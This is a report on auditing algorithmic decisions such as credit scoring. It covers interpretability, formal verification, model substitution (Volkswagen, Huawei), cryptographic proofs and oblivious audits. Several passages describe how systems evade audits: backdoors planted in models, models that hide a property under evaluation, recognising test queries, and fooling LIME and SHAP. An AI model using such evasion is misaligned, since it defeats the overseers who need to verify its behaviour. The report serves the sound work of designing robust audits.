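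Gradients and attribution methods help the auditor decide where to look. One gradient calculation covers every input, which saves a great deal of time when there are thousands. But gradients reflect only tiny changes, and larger changes may matter more. If a network treats everyone with one to three years in the job alike and adds points at four, the gradient for years in the job is zero for an applicant with two years, even though two more would get her the loan.

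The auditor can also run attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME on the inspected model instead of relying on the provider's results, but these methods have weaknesses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, report that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Some methods have proved insensitive to the model's parameters, and an explanation that doesn't change when the model does is of little use to an auditor. Barez and colleagues recommend attribution for initial auditing and debugging, but consider it insufficient for finding out how the network computed its answer.

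A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal values. If a probe can predict applicants' ethnicity from those values, the network contains information about ethnicity. But the network doesn't necessarily use that information to score applicants. It could be there simply because income and address correlate with ethnicity.

To find out whether the network uses the information, the auditor has to change the internal values and see whether the output changes. In one intervention, called activation patching, the auditor runs the refused applicant through the network but replaces one internal value with the corresponding value from her unflagged neighbour's run. If the refusal turns into an acceptance, that value carries at least part of the flag's effect in this case. Barez and colleagues sketch how an automated agent could audit a model that conceals a gender bias. The agent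 would use a probe to look for gender information and to find a direction in which to push the internal values, then test whether pushing them changes the model's behaviour.

Negative results from interventions are harder to interpret. A network can have several routes to the same output, and another route may compensate when the auditor disables one. The auditor could then wrongly conclude that the disabled part had played no role.

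Current methods work best on narrow questions. Most techniques for tracing a circuit (the internal components that together produce a behaviour) explain why a language model produced one particular token (a word or part of a word). A written credit assessment may run to hundreds of tokens, and Barez and colleagues describe explaining behaviour that unfolds over many tokens as a remaining challenge. Some techniques also require the researcher to train a more readable stand-in for parts of the model. This can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with 9 billion parameters and, according to the survey, remains intractable for frontier models. A stand-in can also produce the same outputs as the original by a different route, in which case the auditor is studying a mechanism that the provider's model does not have.

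Careful researchers have misunderstood even very small networks. In 2023 one team published an explanation of how such networks had learned a type of algebra. A second team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. Barez and colleagues therefore want auditors to state how much of a model they examined. For example, an auditor might report finding no use of postcodes in the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores, which is a much weaker claim than saying the model does not use postcodes.

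The reason to try these methods anyway is that behavioural tests can miss a property no matter how many are run. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that a model that suppresses a property during an evaluation can leave the same record as a model without it. The paper supports piloting internal methods, with clear limits on what they can establish at the current scale of models. For an ordinary credit network that takes a few dozen numbers, the auditor can usually answer more questions with less effort by using the simpler tests on inputs.

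### Proving a property for every possible applicant

Unlike sampling or the study of internal values, formal verification can produce a proof that covers every input. The auditor writes a set of equations and inequalities describing a violation, in which two copies of the network receive the same permitted inputs but different values of the forbidden feature, and reach different decisions. A program called a solver then either finds an incoherent pair, meaning inputs that fit this description, or proves that none exists.

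*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents PyFair, a tool that builds a double network of this kind and searches it for such pairs. A proof has to cover the whole range of inputs, and *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) warns that the many verification methods designed to check inputs near a single case are not enough. Proofs over the full range are feasible for some small classifiers. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) used an existing verifier, Fairify, to obtain them for the untrained networks from which its training method starts.

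The difficulty comes from the rectified linear units, or ReLUs, that most of these networks contain in large numbers. A ReLU is active when it receives a positive number, which it passes on unchanged, and it replaces a negative number with zero. If the auditor knew which ReLUs were active, the network would reduce to a weighted sum like the lender's formula, and standard methods would solve the problem quickly. But each ReLU can be active or inactive, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ cases. If the 23 neurons in each of Le Merrer and Trédan's credit networks were ReLUs, there would be at most 8.4 million cases, few enough for a computer to check one by one. Two copies side by side would have up to 70 trillion cases, and a network with 300 ReLUs would have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

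In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe a solver that avoids most of the cases. It starts with values that may break the ReLU rule, repairs them step by step, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repeated repairs fail. They tested it on 45 networks from a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLUs. Earlier specialised tools had handled a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. They proved, among other properties, that the system always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away.

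Katz and colleagues also argued that the general problem is NP-complete. Problems in this class have solutions that are easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds them efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one. The argument turns a well-known logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three conditions, and the task is to find yes-or-no values that make at least one condition true in every clause. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true conditions and 0 for false ones, a single ReLU is enough to compute

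y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

For each clause, the network computes 1 if at least one condition is true and 0 otherwise. It then adds up these results, and the total equals the number of clauses only if the values solve the puzzle. A method that could quickly determine, for any network, whether the output can reach a given number would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) later showed that the problem is hard even for networks with just one layer. The original argument didn't limit how long the numbers in a solution could be, and without such a limit, checking a solution might not be easy. The expanded version of the 2021 paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proved the limit.

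Even with full access, it is easier to prove a violation than to rule one out. Once somebody has found an incoherent pair, anyone with the model can confirm it by running two cases, while proving that no such pair exists may take impossibly long. These are worst cases, and solvers often do much better. The test problems that Ladner and colleagues describe from the 2026 competition include an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The problems designed around the transformer, the architecture behind language models, used two far smaller image networks of about 70,000 parameters, deliberately kept shallow and narrow. They tested only whether very slight changes to a given picture could alter its classification. No network in the competition came near the billions of parameters in a large language model. Credit models with a few dozen inputs are much better candidates for this kind of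 proof.

### Limits that remain with full access

Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, concerns what programs do, as opposed to how their code looks. For any property of behavior that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can decide correctly for every possible program whether it has that property. People often cite the theorem as proof that nobody can verify software.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether its output ever depends on a postcode. If one existed, someone could take any program P and write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, scores people by postcode. The new program's output would depend on postcodes only if P finishes, so the checker would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can determine this for all programs.

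The theorem leaves open whether someone can settle the question for a particular function, such as a single scoring model, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) notes. A typical scoring model takes a fixed number of inputs, each with a limited range, and always finishes, so in principle the auditor can run it on every input. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves new limits of this kind for AI agents, but also states that exact evaluation is possible for restricted models with fixed-length inputs.

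A model can have too many possible inputs for an auditor to test them all. An auditor who can run 100,000 cases a second could test every input of a model with 24 yes-or-no features in under three minutes. With 60 such features, the same auditor would need about 365,000 years, and would have to use formal verification or test only a sample.

Deliberate concealment also limits what an auditor can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest developer can plant some flaws that no feasible inspection would find, even with the weights and training data.

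Proxies are a more common problem. The lender's formula contains no term for ethnicity, but suppose 60% of people in flagged districts belong to a minority that makes up 10% of the population elsewhere. The flag then carries much of the information about ethnicity that the lender is not supposed to use. The auditor can discover this only with data about the people who live in those districts, which the lender may not hold and may have no right to collect.

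In a complicated model, the proxy may be a combination of inputs that each look harmless alone. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) presents a method for finding the parts of a trained model that strongly predict protected information. The method requires white-box access, and someone must still decide whether each proxy is acceptable, because some are legitimate. A lender might defend the flag by arguing that loans in those districts default more often, and no analysis of the formula can determine whether that reason is good enough.

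Some causes lie outside the model. A filter may discard applications before the model scores them, or an employee may approve some people who score 7 and turn down others. The auditor can detect this by comparing the model's outputs with the final decisions in the records, but needs documents and interviews to explain it. If the lender never advertises in flagged districts, the people it misses do not appear in its records. Kim (2017) argues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes and not in the code, so even carefully designed software cannot guarantee fair results.

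### Whether source code is enough

Kim's essay was a reply to Kroll and colleagues, who had argued that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated process is fair. They argued that it is often insufficient because most people cannot read code and experts overlook errors in it. They also pointed out that in machine learning, the code contains the training method but not the rule the system learned from data. Finally, people may doubt that the provider applied the disclosed rule to them, and they cannot confirm this from the code.

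Kroll and colleagues considered disclosure unnecessary because providers can prove some things without it. A provider can publish a commitment, a digital fingerprint that fixes its rule in advance, and then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it applied that rule to everyone without revealing it. This is useful when publishing the rule would do harm, for example by teaching tax evaders which entries trigger an audit. But they acknowledge that a consistently applied rule can still be a bad one. A lender could prove that it applied the same formula to every applicant, even if that formula took 3 points from everyone in a flagged district.

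The argument that disclosure is not enough is strong when only the code is disclosed, but much weaker when an auditor also receives the weights and data and can run the system. The weights contain the learned rule, which the code lacks, and the auditor can run the system to test what they could not work out by reading. Casper and colleagues conclude that such access allows substantially more scrutiny than queries alone. Kroll and colleagues themselves rank white-box tests above black-box ones, and their objections about gaming and trade secrets apply mainly to publication, which an on-site audit avoids. Kroll (2018) also argued, in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, that algorithms are fundamentally understandable.

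Auditors have to ask for the training data explicitly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that access to a model's weights, code and training procedure typically does not include it. Without that data, an auditor can confirm that the lender's formula deducts 3 points for a flag, but not whether past defaults justify that number.

Kroll and colleagues are most convincing when they argue that providers must design systems for later review. Suppose a lender picks at random which borderline applicants to accept. If it does not record the random numbers, it can repeat the draw until a favoured applicant wins, and any outcome will look legitimate. An auditor who arrives a year later cannot tell which draw came first, even with full access to the code, weights and data.

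## Showing that the inspected model is the one in use

In model substitution, the provider shows the auditor one model and uses another on the public. Suppose the lender prepares a second formula for the auditor's visit, identical to the one in use except that it has no postcode flag. The auditor can read it, run any case through it and correctly prove that no applicant's postcode changes the score. But that proof doesn't apply to the formula used on the applicant in the flagged district, which gave her a 6. The formula shown to the auditor would have given her a 9.

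The inspected model can also differ from the one in use without the provider meaning to deceive anyone. The provider may update the model the week after the visit, run several versions at once, or lose track of which source code produced the program on its servers. In each case the auditor has to show that the code or weights they examined correspond to the file the provider installed, and that this file produced the decisions people received.

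### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen misled examiners using the same software that ran in its customers' cars. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, its engineers began designing a diesel engine for the US market in 2006 and turned to cheating when they realised that they could not both meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides and build a car that enough people would buy. US laboratories test cars on rollers, following speed patterns that regulators publish. Volkswagen's software recognised those patterns and switched to a mode that met the limit. On the road it cut back the emissions controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's timeline, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016 were affected.

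In 2014 the engineers improved the detection by having the software also check the steering wheel's angle. They installed the change in cars already on the road through software updates, which the company told regulators were meant to improve durability and emissions. An examiner who had studied the software before the update would have seen a version that many cars no longer ran.

Comparing the test with ordinary use exposed Volkswagen's fraud. In March 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published road measurements that differed greatly from the laboratory results. Regulators then questioned Volkswagen for more than 18 months. The company's explanations, supported by test results, data and presentations, falsely blamed innocent mechanical problems. The EPA issued its notice of violation on September 18, 2015. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection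 with Conspiracy* records that the company later admitted three felonies and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. A civil settlement also required Volkswagen to test cars in use with the type of portable equipment that had been used to detect the fraud.

The regulators had the real cars but tested them as black boxes. An examiner with the source code could at least have looked for a branch that depended on the speed pattern or the steering wheel. White-box access therefore offers some protection against a system that behaves differently under test, but not if the provider removes the branch from the copy it hands over.

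### Huawei's source code

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), one of the longest-running examples of on-site inspection, opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an arrangement between the Chinese company and the British government. Its staff examined the source code of equipment for British telephone networks. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff needed the clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers, and the accountants Ernst & Young checked the centre's independence every year. In 2018 the centre had 38 employees, completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues.

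After eight years of examining Huawei's source code, reviewers in Banbury still could not show that it matched the software in use. Network equipment runs binaries, which a compiler produces from source code. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) concluded that nobody could be confident that the source code in Banbury was precisely the code used to build the binaries in British networks.

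The natural test is to compile the source code and compare the result with the installed file. Huawei's build process prevented this. Some of its tools were non-deterministic, so the same source code could produce different binaries. Its build machines still held remnants of earlier builds, and components with apparently identical version numbers differed significantly. Huawei had managed a repeatable build of one broadband product, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other versions the networks did not have. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that supervised the work, attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

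Matching improved once Huawei put effort into it. By the time of the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), the reviewers had matched source code to binaries for eight product builds. However, each match was a special project, and the agency doubted that Huawei could keep it up. The four British operators also used five versions of the same 5G base station, so the centre had to analyse each one separately. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) again counted eight matching builds and recorded Huawei's commitment to provide them for every official release sold to British carriers from December 2020. Matching is feasible, but this inspection took about nine years to get that far, and a match does not show whether the code is any good.

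### Fixing the file

A reproducible build avoids the problem in Banbury. The provider records the source code, libraries, compiler and compiler settings, and removes anything that varies between builds, such as the time of compilation. The auditor then builds the program on a clean machine and should get exactly the same file. The equivalent for a trained model would be repeating the training, which is often too expensive, so the auditor usually has to start from the finished weights.

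The provider then publishes a commitment to the file, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file and a secret random number. Nobody can recover the file from the fingerprint, and the provider cannot feasibly find a second file that matches it, so the commitment fixes the file. Without the random number, outsiders could identify a simple model by trial and error. If they guessed that the lender's formula had three whole-number weights between −10 and 10, they could compute the fingerprints of all 9,261 combinations and see which one matched.

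During the visit, the auditor checks that the file they are inspecting produces the published fingerprint. A match proves that the file has not changed since the lender published the fingerprint, but not that the lender ever used the file. A lender could publish the fingerprint of the formula without the flag and go on scoring people with the formula that includes it.

### Replaying decisions

The auditor can replay past decisions to test whether the inspected model produced them. This means drawing cases at random, feeding their inputs into the model and comparing the results with what people actually received. If 1% of decisions came from another model and would replay differently, 300 replays would include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If the share were one in 1,000, the auditor would need about 3,000 replays for the same chance.

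A replay can produce the same decision even when a different model made the original one. If the lender shows the formula without the flag, only applicants whose outcome the flag changed will produce mismatches. If a second model handles 1% of cases but reaches a different decision in only a fifth of those, 300 replays have a 45% chance of finding a mismatch. Comparing scores as well as decisions helps, because every flagged applicant's original score would be 3 points lower than the replayed score.

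None of this works if the lender supplies the records, because it can rewrite its log to match the clean formula. The auditor needs outcomes from the people who received them, or from another body that got a copy at the time. But people who volunteer their outcomes are not a random sample, so the 95% figure does not apply to them. The audit can be both independent and random if the lender publishes a commitment to its whole log every day and sends each applicant a receipt for her own entry. The auditor can then draw entries at random and ask those applicants whether their entries are correct. Anyone with a receipt but no entry can show that the log is incomplete.

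Exact replay is harder for large models. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100, but adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, which brings the total to 101. A large model performs billions of such operations, and their order can depend on the processor and on how many other requests the server is handling. The difference is usually negligible in a credit score, but in a language model it can change which of two almost equally likely words is chosen, and the rest of the text may then diverge. Many services also deliberately choose words partly at random. For a language model, checking how probable the recorded text is under the inspected model is therefore a better test than trying to reproduce the text exactly.

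### Proofs that keep the model secret

A provider can tie its decisions to a committed model without showing the model to anyone, by means of zero-knowledge proofs. In the simplest case, the lender wants to prove that its formula gives no weight to the postcode flag. It commits to each weight separately. For a weight w it picks a secret random number r and publishes C = g^w × h^r, where g and h are public. The arithmetic is of a kind in which nobody can feasibly work back to the exponents. If the weight is zero, C is simply h^r, and the lender has to show only that it knows r:

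1. The lender picks a new random number k and sends A = h^k.
2. The auditor replies with a random number c.
3. The lender sends z = k + c × r.
4. The auditor checks that h^z equals A × C^c.

For an honest lender, both sides equal h^(k + cr). A lender with any other weight could prepare an answer for at most one value of c, and would have to guess which one the auditor would send. The auditor learns nothing about r, because k masks it, and never sees the weights on income and employment. The lender can then prove to each applicant that her score came from the same committed weights, which prevents it from using a different model for her decision or inventing a new surrogate for each person it refuses.

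*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) presents proofs of this kind for small neural networks. Each customer receives a decision, a distance ε and a proof. The distance is supposed to mean that anyone whose permitted features are within ε of the customer's gets the same decision, regardless of sex or any other sensitive feature.

To find ε, the bank uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the possible inputs into flat-sided regions and acts as a weighted sum inside each one. The search starts in the customer's region and always crosses the nearest unexplored side next, until it reaches a side where the decision changes. The bank repeats this for each value of the sensitive feature and reports the smallest distance. It then proves five things about the search:

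- the first region contains the customer and belongs to the committed network;
- the distances are correct;
- each new region borders the previous one;
- the last side lies on the boundary between decisions;
- the search took the sides in the right order.

Two further proofs cover the choice of the smallest distance and the decision itself.

The smallest distance has the intended meaning only if the customer would get the same decision under every value of the sensitive feature. The paper's algorithm and list of proofs both omit that comparison. A network that accepted all men and refused all women would have no decision boundary within either group, so the search would find no problem. The experiments would not have revealed this, because Yadav and colleagues produced their unfair networks by letting them overfit the data. The gap looks easy to close with one more proof per value, but an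 auditor should insist on those proofs.

The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of at most eight neurons each. On the German Credit data, each customer's proof took 1.17 minutes to generate on average and was 43.5 kilobytes in size. Customers could check their proofs in seconds. Yadav and colleagues concede that the method may not be feasible for very large models.

Other systems let a provider prove how it trained a model. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), Confidential-PROFITT (2023) lets a provider prove, without revealing a decision tree or its data, that it trained the tree under fairness constraints. The proof covers the training, not individual refusals. ZKAudit, presented in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), is more general. The provider publishes fingerprints of its data and weights and proves that honest training on that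 data produced those weights. An auditor can later request any function of the data and weights, such as a count of flagged applicants, and receive the result with a proof that it is correct. ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture and cannot detect whether the provider tampered with the data before training.

*FairZK* (2025) worked at a far larger scale, proving fairness for a model of 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. It calculates a measure of fairness from the weights and some aggregate information about the inputs, without running the model on individual cases inside the proof. This is much faster, but the result describes only the model as a whole. For language models, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents proofs that a model with committed weights achieves a stated result, such as a certain average error, on a public set of texts. Such a figure would not help an applicant understand why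 the model turned her down.

A sound proof can also mislead if the provider knows the test data in advance. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that such a provider can prepare a model that passes an audit with a valid proof but behaves quite differently on new cases. They found six of nine published schemes at least partly vulnerable. Fixing this takes little effort if the provider commits to its model before the auditor draws fresh test cases.

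### Secure hardware

Attestation by secure hardware gives a weaker guarantee than a mathematical proof but works better with large models. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer where even the machine's owner cannot alter a running program. The provider loads the model into this area, and the processor computes a fingerprint of the code and weights and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the fingerprint with that of the inspected file. The protected program can then sign each decision together with its inputs, so an applicant can check that the inspected model produced her decision.

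*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes this for research funding, so that an applicant or an appeals board could verify how a model had assessed a proposal. According to the paper, zero-knowledge proofs are stronger in principle but still too slow to be practical for language models with tens of billions of parameters.

Attestation requires everyone to trust the chip's manufacturer. The signature identifies the model file but doesn't show whether the model is fair, so somebody still has to inspect it. A provider could also run the attested model on one server and send awkward cases to another, so every applicant, not just the auditor, needs a signed result.

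### Hiding the auditor's questions

An auditor who only sends queries faces a related problem, because the provider may recognise them and answer differently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation which found that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public advertisement library, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The regulators then saw fewer scams, and Meta avoided the cost of checking its advertisers systematically.

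A provider can pass an audit by altering very few answers. Suppose an auditor compares acceptance rates for 200 men and 200 women. Each altered answer moves one group's rate by half a percentage point, so a provider that exceeds the permitted gap by one percentage point needs to change only two answers.

The protocol of Godinot and colleagues hides from the provider which answers the auditor looks at. The two sides agree on a large set of candidate cases. The provider records its model's decision on each case in a table and commits to that table. The auditor then picks a random subset of the cases and retrieves the model's decisions on them through private information retrieval. In a simplified version, an auditor who wants the third of five answers encrypts the list 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and sends it to the provider. The provider multiplies each answer by the corresponding encrypted number and adds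 up the products, which this type of encryption allows without decrypting anything. The total is an encrypted copy of the third answer, which only the auditor can read.

Retrieval was fairly quick, taking about 1 millisecond from a 128-kilobyte table, 117 milliseconds from a 1-gigabyte table and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gigabyte one. These times exclude the preparation, in which the provider has to run its model on every candidate.

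To catch a provider that falsifies the table, the auditor includes some cases whose true output they already know, for example because they obtained it earlier as an ordinary customer. If the provider has altered a share s of the answers and fails to recognise a known case with probability q, then k known cases expose it with probability 1 − (1 − qs)^k. Godinot and colleagues calculated this for a provider that wants to hide half of the gap between two groups. With 50 known cases, the chances of detection were as follows:

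| Data and groups compared | Ordinary audit | Oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| COMPAS predictions of reoffending, by race | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Hate speech on social media, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The near doubling depends on how cautious the provider is. A provider that doesn't know which cases count must narrow the gap by more than the rule requires, in case the gap is larger in the random subset. Godinot and colleagues assumed that the provider wants an 80% chance of passing. With their formula and sample sizes, the safety margin is larger than the permitted gap in all seven of their comparisons, so the calculation assumes that the provider erases the gap entirely, which takes twice as much falsification. A bolder provider could narrow the gap only to the limit and pass about half the time. It would then alter the same share of answers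 as in an ordinary audit and run the same risk of detection. The protocol would still make passing uncertain, which is worth the added burden. But for rare groups, as in the hate speech data, the provider would usually escape detection either way. Other researchers have studied audits that use the auditor's prior knowledge of the correct answers, which the provider must not be able to guess.

### Substitution behind language model interfaces

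Businesses that make decisions with a language model often rent it through an online interface and cannot see which model answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could save money by storing the weights with less precision, sending a random share of requests to a cheaper model, or using the advertised model only when it recognises a well-known test question. A lender that rents its model might give an auditor everything it has in good faith and still be wrong about which model scored its applicants.

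Tests for such substitution have multiplied in 2026, but they don't reliably distinguish fraud from ordinary changes of settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that flagged a different base model 78% of the time. It flagged a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words, only 8% of the time. But it also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model switched between minimal and high reasoning effort. A positive result therefore justifies further questions but doesn't by itself prove substitution.

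*API-TAIL* (2026) covers providers that substitute another model in only a small share of requests. The auditor collects ordinary responses, then runs the advertised model on their own computer to calculate how likely it would have been to produce each word. The comparison has to allow for the settings and hidden instructions that honest providers choose but seldom document. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) needs even less information, using only the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services display.

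API-TAIL needs the weights of the advertised model, which outsiders have only if the developer has published them. An on-site auditor has them either way, and could bring users' saved responses into the secure room to calculate how probable each one is under the inspected model. Like replaying decisions through the lender's formula, this would test whether the inspected model is the one in use, but it wouldn't require the model to produce the same words twice.

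### What can replace a visit

A zero-knowledge proof can replace an on-site visit if the model is small and somebody has already specified the property to prove. If the only question is whether the lender's formula gives weight to postcodes, a proof with every decision is better than a visit, because it covers every applicant and continues after an inspection would have ended. But somebody has to think of checking for postcodes, and the proof wouldn't detect outdated inputs. It would confirm that the formula scored an applicant correctly even if it used an address she left two years ago. An auditor who can trace inputs, read documents and question staff might find such problems without knowing beforehand what to look for.

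Oblivious audits and tests of language model interfaces also work from outside. However, oblivious audits only measure a gap between groups and the interface tests only identify a model, so neither gives the reason for a refusal.

Commitments, reproducible builds, replay and attestation cannot replace an inspection, because none of them shows what a model does or why. They give people a reason to believe that the inspection's findings apply to the model that decided their cases. Most need the provider's cooperation before the decisions are made, which an auditor who arrives after a complaint will not have. Replay needs only past cases and the model, so it makes sense to collect applicants' decision letters before the visit and not show them to the lender. A lender that doesn't know which letters the auditor holds can be sure of passing only if its model reproduces the decisions in every letter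 it sent.

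## Experiments on whether provider explanations are true

Proofs can show that a false explanation may go unnoticed, but not whether explanations given in practice are false. To test that, researchers need cases where they already know the true reason for a decision. They have created such cases by buying advertisements themselves, building models that discriminate in a known way, and planting hints for language models to find.

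An explanation can fail in three ways. A provider can mislead deliberately, like the lender that left the postcode flag out of its refusal letter. An honest lender can run SHAP or LIME and pass on a wrong ranking from the tool. A lender that uses a language model can forward the model's written reasoning, which may be mostly about an applicant's employment even though the name of her school changed the decision.

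### Facebook's ad explanations

An advertiser on Facebook chooses the attributes of the people it wants to reach, so a researcher who buys an ad knows what the explanation should contain. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, used this to check the explanations given by the "Why am I seeing this?" button. They recruited 35 volunteers, whose browsers recorded 26,173 ads and their explanations. They then ran 135 small campaigns for holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice, aimed at those volunteers, and bid about three times the suggested price so that Facebook would show the ads. Ninety-six campaigns reached at least one volunteer.

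In 79 campaigns, the researchers targeted people who had two or three attributes at once, and each explanation named only one. When two attributes were of the same type, such as two interests, Facebook named the more common one in all 52 explanations. An advertiser could therefore hide a rare, sensitive attribute behind a very common one, such as using Facebook on a mobile device, which applied to two billion people.

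Some explanations were also misleading. The researchers chose no location in 65 campaigns, yet every explanation added that the advertiser might want to reach people living in or near the volunteer's location. Andreou and colleagues did not believe that Facebook was doing this on purpose. A Facebook spokesperson told Quartz that the company was working to fix the location problem, and defended the explanations' use of "may" by saying that people might see an ad for reasons other than the advertiser's choices.

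The study also contains evidence in Facebook's favour. The one attribute that an explanation presented as certain was one the researchers had chosen, and volunteers with the same attributes received the same explanation. So the main defect was that the explanations left information out. But the test covered only the advertiser's choices. Facebook also runs an auction among advertisers and predicts which ads suit which users, and neither the button nor the study explained those steps.

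That part has since grown, because Facebook's parent company, Meta, now encourages advertisers to let its AI find the audience. In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) collected 3,868 ads from 201 participants. Among ads for local businesses and events, 67% had explanations that mentioned only generic facts such as age, language, gender and living in the United States. The researchers did not place these ads, so they could not compare the explanations with the advertisers' settings. If a local business left the targeting to Meta, a generic explanation would accurately describe what the business chose, but the user would still learn nothing about why the ad reached her.

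The researchers also tested whether people could act on what they learned. They asked some participants to tell Facebook to show them less of a topic. The average share of ads about parenting fell from 16.3% to 13.9% among those who did so, and rose from 13.0% to 19.1% among those who did not. The difference was not statistically significant, but only 46 people used the control for that topic. The researchers had also asked many participants to visit parenting companies' websites, which may have attracted more such ads. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the control fails, though it supports that conclusion more than it supports the control working.

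Researchers who neither buy ads nor see the system can describe explanations but cannot check whether they are true. *Behind the Feed* (2026) classified 210 notices on six social media platforms and found that users could seldom verify or contest what they were told, especially about recommendations. According to the paper, this kind of study cannot determine how accurate the notices are.

### Fairwashing

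Facebook's omissions may have been careless design. Other researchers have asked how well a provider could do if it set out to deceive. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, imagined a company facing a group of people who complain together and demand one explanation that covers them all. Their software, LaundryML, searches for a short list of if-then rules that imitates the company's model but looks fairer than it is. It gives each list a penalty and prefers the lowest:

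penalty = (1 − β) × errors + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Errors are the share of the model's decisions that the list fails to reproduce. Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. Suppose β is 0.5 and λ is 0.005. A list of five rules with 5% errors and a gap of 12 percentage points scores 0.025 + 0.06 + 0.025 = 0.11. Another list of five rules with 9% errors and a gap of 6 points scores 0.10, so the software selects it even though it is less accurate.

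The researchers trained one model on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, and another to predict which defendants in Florida would reoffend.

| Model | Real gap between groups | Gap in the explanation | Decisions the explanation matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by gender | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending, by race | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

The first explanation is more worrying because it halves the apparent gap while contradicting only about one in eleven decisions. A complainant who found a mismatch would not have proved deception, since honest simplifications also get some cases wrong. The second explanation contradicts a quarter of the decisions, which a group of people comparing their cases would probably notice.

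Deception became much easier when the company could answer each person separately, as expected from the public relations attack. Aïvodji and colleagues took 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected and whose neighbourhood in the data showed a gap of more than 5 points. With enough weight on fairness, the software found a perfectly fair-looking explanation for each woman.

Adding new complainants is not a dependable way to expose a false explanation. The 2019 experiments suggested that it might work, because the rules fitted people outside the original group slightly less well. But *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2021) showed that such explanations can carry over to people outside that group.

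### Misleading LIME and SHAP

A regulator might refuse the provider's explanation and run LIME or SHAP itself. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a provider can defeat this too if the regulator has only black-box access. Both tools rely on altered copies of a case, which often look unnatural. For example, a copy of a loan application might describe a 25-year-old with 20 years in the same job. The provider can train a second model to recognise such copies. Its system then applies the discriminatory rule to cases that look real and a harmless rule to cases that look like copies.

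Slack and colleagues tried this with models that decided on race or gender alone. They used data on 6,172 defendants scored by COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending, along with crime figures for 1,994 communities and the German Credit data. The harmless rule used one or two irrelevant features as decoys. The table gives the share of test cases in which the attack removed race or gender from first place in the explanation.

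| Data | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | Not tested |

In the attack on SHAP, the provider's system sometimes misclassified real people as copies and gave them the harmless rule's decision, so it matched the original discriminatory model in only 91% of COMPAS cases, 80% of credit cases and 75% of communities. The attack on LIME preserved every decision.

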